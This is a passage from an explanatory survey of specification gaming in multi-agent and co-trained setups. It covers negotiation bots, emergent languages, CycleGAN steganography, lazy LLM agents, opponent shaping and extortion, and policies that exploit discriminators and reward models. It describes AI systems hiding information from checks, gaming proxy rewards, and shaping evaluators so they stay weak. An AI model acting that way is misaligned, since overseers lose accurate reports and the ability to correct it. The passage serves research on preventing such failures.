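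To fix this, they froze one bot after the imitation stage and gave the other an extra update on human dialogues after every four reinforcement learning updates. The human dialogues kept the learning bot's English usable but did not keep its strategy human-like, and it could now exploit a partner that never adapted. Across all negotiations, it averaged 7.1 points to the frozen bot's 4.2, but 4.3 to people's 5.0. The bot that only imitated people had averaged 4.7 against them, so practice had slightly lowered the average score against people. Bots trained or programmed to maximise reward tended to repeat the same demand in different words. This worked on the frozen bot, but people often walked away.

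In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) gave two bots meaningless symbols and let them invent a language. One bot sees an object that has one of four colours, one of four styles and one of four shapes. The other has to find out two of these attributes by asking two questions, and both bots earn the same reward for a correct answer. The proxy is accuracy on the training objects, and the intended objective is a language whose symbols stand for attributes, so that the bots can describe objects they have never seen.

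With 64 symbols each, the bots were right every time on the training objects but only 25.6 per cent of the time on new ones. The answering bot mostly ignored the questions and gave each training object its own pair of symbols, so the code did not cover new objects. Cutting the vocabulary to 3 symbols for questions and 12 for answers raised accuracy on new objects to 38.5 per cent. Accuracy was highest, at 74.4 per cent, when the answering bot had 4 symbols and its memory was erased between questions, so that a symbol could no longer mean one thing in the first round and another in the second. These figures are rough because the test had only about 13 objects. The designers could choose these limits only because they already knew how many attributes and values the language had to cover.

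Image-translation networks can hide a private code inside a picture. CycleGAN trains one network, F, to turn aerial photographs into maps and another, G, to turn maps into photographs. It uses unpaired examples, so it has no correct map to compare with each photograph. Instead, it checks whether each image survives a round trip, by minimising

‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖,

where x is a photograph and y is a map. Discriminators, which are models trained to tell generated images from real ones, check that the results look realistic. A low round-trip error plays the same part as a high reward. It is the proxy, and the intended objective is a map whose visible content describes the photograph.

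That objective conflicts with the proxy, because many photographs correspond to the same map. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, noticed that G could restore a pattern of black dots on a white roof even though the map showed only solid grey there. F had encoded the missing details in faint, fine-grained variations in the map, and G had learned to decode them. Noise of about 3 levels out of 256, too faint to see, changed the reconstruction almost as much as stronger noise did. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction. As training went on, smaller and smaller changes to a map were enough to make G produce a chosen photograph, which suggests that G was adapting to make the encoding easier.

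Chu and colleagues suggested giving the map an extra channel to hold the leftover details. That would remove the need to hide them, but it wouldn't make the visible map more informative. They also suggested preventing the networks from hiding information. *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) does this for microscope images of cell nuclei by filtering the finest detail out of each generated image. The filter also removes real detail, such as small spots inside the nuclei, so it suits only tasks that don't need that detail.

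### Teammates that leave the work to others

A shared reward measures how well the team did, but not how much each agent contributed. Working out each agent's contribution is called the credit assignment problem. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) describe how this problem can produce a "lazy agent" in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*. For example, suppose two footballers get a reward of 1 whenever their team scores. One scores with 50 per cent of her shots and the other with 10 per cent (the percentages are invented). Whenever the weaker player shoots instead of passing to the stronger one, the team's expected reward falls from 0.5 to 0.1. She therefore learns not to shoot, and never gets the practice that might have made her a good striker.

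This is more a failure of learning than a reward hack, because the team finds no loophole and may score lower than two good strikers would have. It comes closer to specification gaming if the designers wanted two capable players but rewarded only goals, or if an agent earns credit for work that achieves nothing.

Sunehag and colleagues' remedy is to learn each agent's share of the team's expected return. If hᵢ is what agent i has observed and done so far and aᵢ is its next action, they approximate the team's value Q by a sum:

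Q(h₁, …, h_d, a₁, …, a_d) ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + … + Q_d(h_d, a_d).

Training adjusts all the terms together so that their sum predicts the shared reward, and each agent then picks the action with the highest value in its own term. The agents can also share network weights, so that what one learns is available to the others. In two-player maze tasks, this combination did much better than a single central learner or separate learners. An older method, difference rewards, bases each agent's reward on its own effect on the team's reward, but designers may not know enough about the whole system to calculate that effect.

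Better credit assignment does not prevent private conventions. Hu and colleagues list value decomposition among the methods that would never choose the 0.9 lever. Preventing laziness can even conflict with preventing private conventions, as *Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (2025) illustrates. It uses a language model to judge each agent's actions on the assumption that its teammates will act optimally, so that no agent learns to compensate for a lazy one. In Overcooked, however, agents that expected perfect partners worked badly with people.

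Lazy agents have reappeared in teams of language models. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies ReMA, a system in which one agent plans how to solve a mathematics problem and another carries out the steps. Both run on the same model with different instructions, and they earn reward for a correct final answer. During training, the second agent increasingly left its turns blank or repeated what the planner had written. To measure each step's influence, Zhang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to that step and recorded how much its predictions for the next step changed. The second agent's measured influence fell almost to zero.

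Zhang and colleagues trace the laziness to the training formula, which divides the weight of each turn by the number of turns in the conversation. If two conversations begin identically and both reach the right answer, one in two turns and the other in four, each turn gets a weight of 1/2 in the first and 1/4 in the second, so training reinforces the shorter one more strongly. Early in training, conversations with a lazy agent tended to be shorter. They claim that the formula also favours short conversations when the answer is wrong, but a larger weight should then mean a larger penalty, so the explanation is incomplete. Removing the division reduced the laziness but did not eliminate it.

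The full repair also credits steps that influence what follows, and lets the second agent discard its earlier work and restart. The table shows average accuracy on seven math problem sets for two sizes of Qwen2.5.

| Method | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, prompting only | 50.24% | 55.41% |
| One agent, trained | 55.08% | 58.05% |
| Two agents, ReMA | 51.97% | 57.24% |
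| Two agents, repaired | 58.43% | 62.49% |

Before the repair, training a team gave worse results than training one agent. The averages are less precise than they look because they weight tests of very different sizes equally. On the 2024 AIME, which has only 30 problems, the smaller repaired team beat the single agent by one problem. Still, removing the credit for influence lowered accuracy on a set of olympiad problems from 52.34 to 45.31 per cent, a larger drop than removing either of the other changes caused. Influence is also a proxy, since a step can change what follows without improving it, but here the reward for correct answers limits how far an agent can exploit that.

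*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, lists free-riding among the recurring forms of reward hacking in such teams. It also describes a clearer case of specification gaming, in which a coordinating model gets a bonus for running helpers in parallel and learns to start helpers that do no useful work. The bonus is meant to encourage the model to divide up large tasks, but it rewards the number of helpers regardless of what they achieve. Kimi PARL, a method for training coordinating models, counters this by adding a reward for finishing the subtasks.

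## Exploiting the way a co-learner updates

The adversary that beat KataGo played against a frozen program, so it could only exploit weaknesses that KataGo already had. If the other agent is still learning, an agent can also influence which weaknesses the other agent develops. Suppose one agent sells every week to another that learns from its purchases. The seller could charge less than cost for a month, until the buyer has learned to stop checking other shops, and then raise its prices. Selling at a loss is a bad response to the buyer's current policy and is profitable only because of what the buyer learns from it.

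Opponent shaping means choosing actions for their effect on how another agent will update its policy. Despite the name, an agent can also shape a partner or an evaluator.

### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns 0. A player always earns more by defecting in a single round, but in a repeated game each player can respond to the other's earlier choices.

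Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can force an unfair split on an opponent who learns. Call the players X and Y, and their average scores s_X and s_Y. X can choose its probabilities of cooperating after each outcome of the previous round so that

s_X − 1 = χ(s_Y − 1)

whatever Y does. The number χ, the extortion factor, is at least 1. The equation compares how much each player earns above the 1 point they would get from mutual defection. For χ = 3, one suitable strategy is the following.

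| Previous round | Probability that X cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| X cooperated, Y defected | 1/2 |
| X defected, Y cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

If Y always defects, play settles into mutual defection and both players average 1. If Y always cooperates, X cooperates in 7 out of 11 rounds on average and defects in the other 4. Y then averages 7 × 3/11 ≈ 1.91, and X averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 ≈ 3.73. X's gain over mutual defection, 2.73, is three times Y's gain of 0.91. Since Y can't raise its own score without raising X's three times as much, Y does best by always cooperating.

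X's fixed strategy works because Y learns. Press and Dyson simulated players who improved their scores in small steps against an extortion factor χ of 5. Each reached the highest score available to it, 1.59 against X's 3.94, though Press and Dyson did not prove that this always happens. X can't demand everything, because Y's best score approaches 1 as χ grows, which leaves Y with no reason to cooperate.

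Related strategies let X fix Y's score at any value from 1 to 3, whatever Y does. X could switch slowly between these strategies to reward Y for any pattern in its last 1,000 moves, and so train Y to produce that pattern.

A player who realises that X might change its strategy can refuse to cooperate until X offers better terms. Extortion also does badly against itself. If both players use a factor of 3, each player's surplus has to be three times the other's, so both are zero. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything* (2012) argues that the family of strategies that includes extortion is unstable in evolving populations. But that family also includes tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move and corresponds to χ = 1, an equal split.

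### Looking one update ahead

Press and Dyson derived extortion with algebra. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, gave agents a learning rule, known as LOLA, that searches for this kind of influence. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected returns. A naive learner changes θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂), as if θ₂ were fixed. A LOLA agent instead tries to increase

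V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η ∇_θ₂ V₂(θ₁, θ₂).

Here Δθ₂ is the opponent's next update, a step of size η in the direction that raises the opponent's own return fastest. That direction depends on θ₁ because agent 1's behavior affects which actions give the opponent a high return. LOLA differentiates through the update, which means it calculates how a small change in θ₁ would alter what the opponent learns next.

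In an invented example, x is how reliably agent 1 returns favours and y is how much agent 2 cooperates. Their returns are V₁ = 3y − x and V₂ = xy. A naive agent 1 lowers x, because each unit of x reduces V₁ by 1. But agent 2's next update adds ηx to y, where η is its learning rate. If η is 0.5, agent 1's return after that update is 3(y + 0.5x) − x = 3y + 0.5x, so LOLA, which accounts for the update, raises x.

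Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. Two naive learners averaged −1.99 each, and two LOLA agents averaged −1.04 each, mostly by learning tit for tat. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54. The naive learner therefore did better against LOLA than against another naive learner, although Foerster and colleagues call LOLA a way to exploit a naive learner.

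LOLA needs the opponent's parameters, or an estimate of them. It also assumes that the opponent is naive, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) describes LOLA agents as "arrogant" because they expect to shape others without having to adapt themselves. This can be disastrous in Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and both lose 100 if neither swerves. Two LOLA agents averaged −85.96 in a later test.

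### Treating a whole learning run as one game

That test comes from Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*. Their method, M-FOS, looks further ahead than LOLA and does not need to know how the opponent learns. It turns the opponent's learning run into a larger game:

1. The shaper chooses a policy for one episode of the ordinary game.
2. The two agents play the episode, and the shaper's score counts as its reward for one step of the larger game.
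3. The opponent updates its policy by its own learning rule.
4. After many such steps, 100 in the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper updates its way of choosing policies to increase its total reward over the whole run. Training then starts again with a new opponent.

An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can solve the larger game. It will accept a loss in early episodes if it can make up that loss against the opponent's later policies, just as an ordinary agent gives up reward now for more later.

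The table shows average scores in the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as in the LOLA experiments. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS both with PPO and with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and alters the best of many candidates. In their main results, they report the better of the two.

| Agent | Opponent | Agent's score | Opponent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Naive | −1.98 | −1.98 |
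| M-FOS | Naive | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS, genetic algorithm | LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS, PPO | LOLA | −1.03 | −1.02 |
| M-FOS | M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

M-FOS therefore exploits LOLA only when M-FOS is trained with a genetic algorithm. The naive learner's score is more striking, because it could have averaged at least −2 by always defecting. M-FOS played tit for tat until the naive learner cooperated, then alternated between extortion and defection, so the naive learner kept adjusting to a policy that M-FOS was about to abandon. When Lu and colleagues replaced the naive learner with an opponent that always found its best response to M-FOS's next policy, M-FOS settled on something close to extortion and averaged −0.71. So extortion works even on a very good learner, but pushing an opponent below the mutual-defection score takes advantage of the opponent's slow learning.

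Two M-FOS agents cooperated only when they trained first against naive learners and then gradually moved on to each other. This schedule was necessary because training two shapers independently is unstable and depends heavily on its starting point.

Advantage Alignment, a 2025 method, works with more than two agents. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives its formula, which adds a term to the usual estimate of how good an action was. The term is in effect a form of reciprocity. The agent gets extra credit for actions that benefit the others when its own recent results have been better than expected, and for actions that harm them when its results have been worse.

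### Shaping between language models

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted model-free shaping to language models. Two copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, played simple repeated games by naming their moves. One copy, the opponent, updated after every episode of 20 rounds, while the other, the shaper, updated only after five episodes. The shaper's prompt also included a running count of the outcomes. The table gives average points per round in games played after training.

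| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the opponent could have earned at least 1 by always defecting, so it had learned to play badly. The shaper first cut back its cooperation, then held it at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it further. Giving an agent a summary of the current episode, without training it across several opponent updates, did not produce the same effect.

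The final scores alone are weaker evidence of shaping, because an agent can also win at matching pennies by exploiting an opponent that is already predictable, without influencing what that opponent learns. The experiments limited moves to single words and used only one small model, so they do not show whether larger models would be easier or harder to shape.

### Which learning rules can be exploited

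*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) gives mathematical limits on how much a player, called the optimizer, can gain from an opponent's learning rule. A learner's regret is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round. A no-regret learner's average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game goes on.

The benchmark for the optimizer's average score is the Stackelberg value, which is what it would get by publicly committing to a mixture of actions and letting the learner choose its best reply. The optimizer can get arbitrarily close to this value against any no-regret learner by playing the committed mixture in every round, adjusted slightly so that the intended reply is strictly the learner's best. Any other reply then gives the learner a lower expected score, so a no-regret learner can use other replies only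 in a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero. The proof assumes that the learner has no action that a mixture of its other actions would always match or beat.

Some learners let the optimizer earn more. Many standard algorithms, including multiplicative weights, are mean-based, meaning they mostly choose the action that would have earned the most so far. Deng and colleagues give an example, shown here with a small number filled in. The optimizer chooses the row and the learner chooses the column, and each cell lists the optimizer's payoff first.

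| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. The optimizer benefits when it plays Bottom and the learner chooses Right, but if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner chooses Middle.

Suppose instead that the optimizer plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500, against a learner that always picks the column with the highest total so far. After the first half, Left has a total of 5, Right has 0 and Middle has −500. Left falls to 0 after five rounds of Bottom, so the learner switches to Right. Middle is now the best reply, but its total takes the whole second half to climb back to 0. The optimizer collects 2 points in each of about 495 rounds, an average of nearly 1 point per round over all 1,000.

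The learner ends with a total of about 0 and has no regret, since no single column would have done better over the whole game. But it would have gained about 495 points if it had played Middle every time it played Right. For a no-swap-regret learner, the average gain from such replacements shrinks to zero. Deng and colleagues prove that the optimizer can't beat the Stackelberg value against such a learner in the long run. Among the rounds where the learner plays a given action, that action must be close to the best reply to the optimizer's average play. Those rounds therefore resemble a game in which the optimizer committed to that average, so the optimizer can't earn more than the Stackelberg value in them.

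Ordinary no-regret learning is enough in two other cases. If the learner has only two actions, the only alternatives to its play are using one action throughout, using the other throughout, or swapping the two. The gain from swapping is the sum of the gains from the other two alternatives, so no regret implies no swap regret. If the game is zero-sum, the learner does at least as well as its best reply to the optimizer's average play, and the optimizer loses whatever the learner gains.

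Matching pennies is zero-sum, so a no-regret learner would lose almost nothing per round in the long run. The language model that lost 0.99 per round must have had high regret, and so must the naive learners that lost 0.20 per round to M-FOS. Researchers often train agents with gradient methods that don't guarantee low regret. Even when a method does, the guarantee applies only to long games, so an opponent can still gain early on.

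### Incentives that the training method reveals

LOLA and M-FOS agents shape their opponents because researchers designed them to. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that a similar effect can appear without anyone intending it. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a system causes in its own inputs. The paper's main example is a news recommender that earns reward for predicting what users will click. It can improve its predictions, or make users more predictable by changing their interests or driving some away.

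A learner that considers only the current prediction doesn't act on the incentive to change its users, but Krueger and colleagues found that an outer layer of training can reveal that incentive. Population-based training, which also produced some of the Overcooked agents, regularly replaces the worst 20 per cent of learners with copies of the best 20 per cent. A learner that has made its own environment easier scores better and gets copied, even if it never planned ahead.

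They tested this with an agent that plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action. Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. The designers wanted the agent to maximise only its current reward, which means defecting. Ordinary training almost always produced defection, but population-based training with large populations often produced cooperation. Even without population-based training, Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, led to persistent cooperation in three of five runs. This happened because an agent that cooperates now has usually just cooperated, so its current reward includes the benefit of that earlier choice.

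In a simulated news service, showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw became less likely to return. Population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster, and changed interests more overall. This extra shift appeared only among learners with more than 60 per cent accuracy. The experiment shows that changing the training method can increase the shift while the reward stays the same. It does not show how real readers behave, because the researchers built the users' reactions into the simulation.

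One proposed fix, context swapping, moves learners between copies of the environment, so when one learner makes its environment easier, the next learner there gets the benefit. This reduced the unwanted behaviour to near normal levels in most of the simple tests but did not work well in the news simulation.

### When shaping defeats the designer's intention

Influencing what others learn is sometimes a system's purpose. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a collision warning, which is meant to change its own inputs by teaching drivers to avoid crashes. The news recommender's designers, by contrast, wanted better predictions of users' existing interests, so changing those interests is specification gaming.

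Shaping can also solve problems that naive learners usually can't. In the stag hunt, both players do best if they hunt a stag together, but hunting hare is safer, and 90 per cent of the naive pairs that Garcia Segura and colleagues trained settled on hare. Pairs that included a shaper consistently hunted stag. The researchers also got both players to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma by changing the shaper's reward so that it was highest when both cooperated. Rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs didn't work, because the shaper then benefited from cooperating while its opponent defected.

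Even extortion can leave both players better off than mutual defection. With an extortion factor of 3, the two players together earn 5.64 points per round, compared with 2 for mutual defection and 6 for mutual cooperation. This outcome satisfies a designer who cares only about the extorter's score and mostly satisfies one who cares about the total, but it fails one who wanted a fair split.

The conflict is most serious when the designer needs the co-learner to learn something. A sparring partner should expose an agent's weaknesses, and an evaluator should become better at spotting bad work. If the agent can steer their updates, it can get more reward by keeping them weak, and its rising reward will look like progress. The shaping experiments described here did not test this case, but they suggest that the danger depends on whether any part of training rewards the agent for results across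 several of its co-learner's updates. Designers may add such a reward without noticing, for example by repeatedly copying the most successful agents in a population.

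## Policies that exploit discriminators and reward models trained alongside them

In many training methods, the reward comes from a second model, the evaluator, which is trained alongside the policy. In each round, the evaluator trains on the policy's behaviour, and its new scores become the policy's reward for the next round. Updating the evaluator should remove mistakes that the policy has started to exploit, but it may also create new ones. If it does, the proxy reward still differs from the intended objective, but on different behaviour.

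### Learning from a discriminator

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, introduced a widely used version of this loop, known as GAIL. It trains an agent to copy an expert from recorded examples. A discriminator D looks at a state s and an action a and estimates the probability that they came from the expert. The discriminator learns to separate the expert's behaviour from the agent's, while the policy π learns to make them hard to separate:

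min_π max_D E_πE[log D(s, a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π).

E_πE is an average over the expert's behaviour, and E_π is an average over the agent's. H(π) measures how random the policy is, and λ sets the weight given to that randomness.

*Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics* (2022) gives the value that a perfect discriminator would reach,

D*(s, a) = ρ_E(s, a) / (ρ_E(s, a) + ρ_π(s, a)),

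where ρ_E and ρ_π are how often the expert and the agent take action a in state s. Suppose an expert driver brakes at a red light in 9 per cent of all steps and the agent does so in 1 per cent. D* is then 0.9, which encourages the agent to brake more. Once the two behave identically, D* is 0.5 everywhere.

In practice, a discriminator has seen only a small sample of behaviour, and the agent's part of that sample comes from slightly outdated versions of its policy. Each policy update moves the agent towards behaviour that the discriminator classifies as expert-like. This improves the agent when the classification is right, but if the discriminator wrongly gives a score of 0.9 to something the expert never does, the agent learns to do it and continues until later discriminator updates correct the score.

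### A reward for not finishing

Even a perfect discriminator can produce a bad reward, because designers still have to convert its output, D, into a reward for the policy to maximise. A common choice is −log(1 − D), which is always positive because D lies between 0 and 1, so the agent earns more the longer an episode lasts. An agent that idles for 200 steps at D = 0.2 collects about 44.6, while one that finishes the task in 20 steps at D = 0.5 collects about 13.9.

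*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) shows that better discriminator training does not remove this bias. In its example, the expert goes from a start to a midpoint and then to a goal. The agent goes to the midpoint, back to the start, to the midpoint again and then to the goal. A perfect discriminator trained on these two routes would give the following rewards.

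| Step | Share of expert's steps | Share of agent's steps | D* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start to midpoint | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| Midpoint back to start | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Midpoint to goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1.10 |

The direct route earns 0.69 + 1.10 = 1.79, and the detour earns 0.69 + 0 + 0.69 + 1.10 = 2.48. The discriminator correctly assigns the backward step zero reward, but that step lets the agent collect the reward for the first step twice.

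The same bias can make imitation look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the trained discriminator with one that output 0.5 for every input. On Hopper, a one-legged robot that has to stay upright to keep going, the agent still reached about a third of the expert's score without using any demonstrations. Another common reward, log D, has the opposite problem. It is always negative, so the agent can gain by ending the episode early, which means failing if the task is to stay upright.

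Their remedy treats the end of an episode as another state for the discriminator to score. In the 200-step example, an agent that finishes after 20 steps, as the expert does, would keep earning 0.69 for each of the remaining 180 steps. Its total would be about 138.6, compared with 44.6 for idling. In two tasks with a simulated robot arm, agents trained with −log(1 − D) but without scores for the end state failed completely despite having 600 human demonstrations, while agents trained with the new method quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations.

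### Differences that do not matter

A discriminator that works from camera images can tell an expert from an agent by differences that have nothing to do with the task, such as an object in the background. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Zolna et al., 2019) explains why this gets worse as the agent improves. At first, the agent's arm keeps dropping a block that the expert's arm lifts, so the discriminator can use either that difference or an irrelevant one. As the agent gets better at lifting the block, the discriminator has to rely more on irrelevant differences, until only those remain.

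A successful lift can then score badly because of the background. If the agent can't influence the background, its reward stops being useful. If it can knock the object out of view, it may be rewarded for doing so. Zolna and colleagues found that GAIL discriminators pick up such irrelevant features in practice and that task performance suffers. They constrain the discriminator to use patterns that matter for the task. One way to do this is to require that it can't distinguish expert from agent using the opening frames of an episode, before either has acted. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) likewise warns that a policy may settle into states that match irrelevant features of the demonstrations without behaving meaningfully.

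In skill discovery there is no expert to imitate, so trivial differences are even more attractive. The best-known method is DIAYN, short for "Diversity Is All You Need", which Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues introduced in 2018. The agent receives a randomly chosen skill number z and acts. A discriminator q then guesses z from each state s that the agent visits, and the agent's reward is

log q(z | s) − log p(z),

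where p(z) is the probability of drawing that number. With eight equally likely skills, a blind guess gives a reward of 0 and a certain, correct guess gives log 8 ≈ 2.08.

The agent and the discriminator both score better when the discriminator guesses correctly, so neither is trained to expose the other's shortcuts. Eight ways of running would earn 2.08 per step, but standing still with one joint at eight slightly different angles would earn the same and is much easier to learn. The designers wanted useful variety, but the proxy rewards any behaviour the discriminator can recognise. Seohong Park and colleagues made this criticism in 2022, arguing that objectives of this kind usually favour static skills over dynamic ones. They proposed an objective that favours skills that take the agent further.

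### Over-optimising a frozen reward model

Language models are commonly trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model (the policy) learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In the simplest version, the reward model stays frozen while the policy trains.

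Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when the policy pushes too hard. They replaced human judges with a fixed "gold-standard" reward model, which labelled the data used to train the proxy reward models. They could then compare the proxy score, which the policy maximised, with the gold score. They measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is larger the more the two policies' probabilities differ. For reinforcement learning, as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) restates it, the gain in gold score follows

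R(d) = d(α − β log d), where d = √KL,

and α and β depend on the reward model's size and training data. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score peaks at a KL of about 7.4 and is back where it started at about 55. The policy then continues to get worse, even if its proxy score is still rising.

The obvious way to limit this exploitation is to penalize the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. The 2024 paper found that the same curve fits methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard, so its evidence is less direct.

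### Retraining with new judgements

A frozen reward model was trained on few answers like those the policy eventually writes. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the natural response of collecting new preferences on the policy's latest answers and retraining the reward model. They ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy, proxy reward models of 70 or 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human judges. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 instructions.

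The gap between the proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round, but progress levelled off after three rounds and some over-optimisation remained after four. In the first round, the gold score collapsed and became negative once the KL passed about 200, whereas in the fourth it stayed positive, even when the reward model used only the newest comparisons. Fresh data therefore helped even when the amount of data didn't increase. Combining the data from all the rounds worked best, though it also gave the reward model up to four times as much data.

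Repairing the evaluator did not fix a policy that had already exploited it. When each round started from the previous round's policy, the average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Restarting from the original policy every round was the most reliable approach, but it discards whatever the policy had learned.

Wolf and colleagues' updates worked partly because the gold model provided new judgements of the answers that the policy had learned to write. In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) get new judgements from a rule-based checker instead. Their reward model scores solutions to mathematics problems by comparing them with a reference answer. After each policy update, it trains on a pair of solutions, one written by the policy and accepted by the checker, and the other a version of it that a language model has altered to reach a wrong answer. The checker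 is a good source of positive examples because 96 per cent of the solutions it accepts are correct. It would be less suitable if used alone, since it accepts only 63 per cent of correct solutions.

The table shows average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems. The averages are recalculated from the individual results because the paper's average for Qwen with the frozen reward model, 38.91 per cent, does not match those results.

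| Reward used in training | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Rule-based checker | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Frozen reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Reward model updated during training | 58.0% | 42.7% |

With the frozen reward model, the reward jumped to nearly 1.0 at around step 120 while accuracy on test problems fell. When the reward model was updated, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept rising.

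Updating the reward model clearly prevented a collapse, but it beat the plain checker by only about half a percentage point. Hong and colleagues' method also needs a checker, which many tasks don't have. It is also unclear how the updates work. The wrong solutions in the training pairs are altered versions of good ones, not the policy's own exploits, so the experiment does not show that the reward model learned to recognise those exploits. Changing the reward model before the policy can settle on an exploit may be enough.

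### Retraining without new judgements

Other co-trained evaluators get no fresh verdicts on quality at all. In distillation, a small student model learns to imitate a larger teacher, often from the teacher's text alone. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, apply the idea behind GAIL to this problem in a method called GAD. For each prompt, a discriminator learns to score the teacher's answer above the student's by minimising

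−log σ(D(teacher's answer) − D(student's answer)),

where D is now a score that can take any value and σ converts the difference into a probability. The student's reward is the score of its own answer. The discriminator learns what separates the two models' answers, whether or not it makes an answer better.

Updating the discriminator still helped a great deal. With a frozen discriminator, the student began to hack its reward after about 300 steps by writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens (word fragments), far longer than the teacher's. Ye and colleagues saw no sign of hacking over thousands of steps when the discriminator trained alongside the student, probably because unusual length makes an answer easy to identify as the student's, so the next update lowers its score. With GPT-5-Chat as the teacher, this joint training raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student from 48.7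 to 50.8, on a scale where 50 means parity with a reference answer. Training the student directly on the teacher's text reached only 49.2.

However, a discriminator trained only on the latest student's answers can forget how to detect earlier faults. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi et al., 2026) describes a student that first makes up facts and then, after an update, refuses to answer. The discriminator now trains only against refusals and loses its ability to detect invented facts, which the student may produce again. Simple self-play has the same weakness and a similar remedy. The paper's remedy is to draw half of each discriminator training batch from a store of 4,096 recent comparisons, while the student still learns only from its current answers.

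The store also makes the reward less sensitive to temporary swings in the student's behaviour. Suppose the teacher gives answers of type A 80 per cent of the time and type B 20 per cent, and the current student does the reverse. The ideal reward for an answer is the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's, so A scores log(0.8/0.2) − log(0.2/0.8) ≈ 2.77 more than B. If recent versions of the student produced A half the time and their answers make up half the batch, the combined share of A is 35 per cent, and A scores only about 2.01 more than B.

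GAD with the store scored higher than ordinary GAD in all 24 comparisons, which covered two students, three judge models and four sets of prompts. The average gains were between 1.0 and 2.0 points, depending on the student and judge. The comparisons are not independent because they share prompts and reference answers. In one run, Ma and colleagues counted how often the discriminator's accuracy on new answers fell below 50 per cent, meaning that it usually preferred the student's answers to the teacher's. This happened six times in 748 updates with ordinary GAD and once with the store. These lapses were brief, since GAD's discriminator was right 89 per cent of the time on average, but they show that a co-trained evaluator can fall behind the student. The store covers only about 16 steps of training, so it would not retain an exploit that disappeared for 100 steps.

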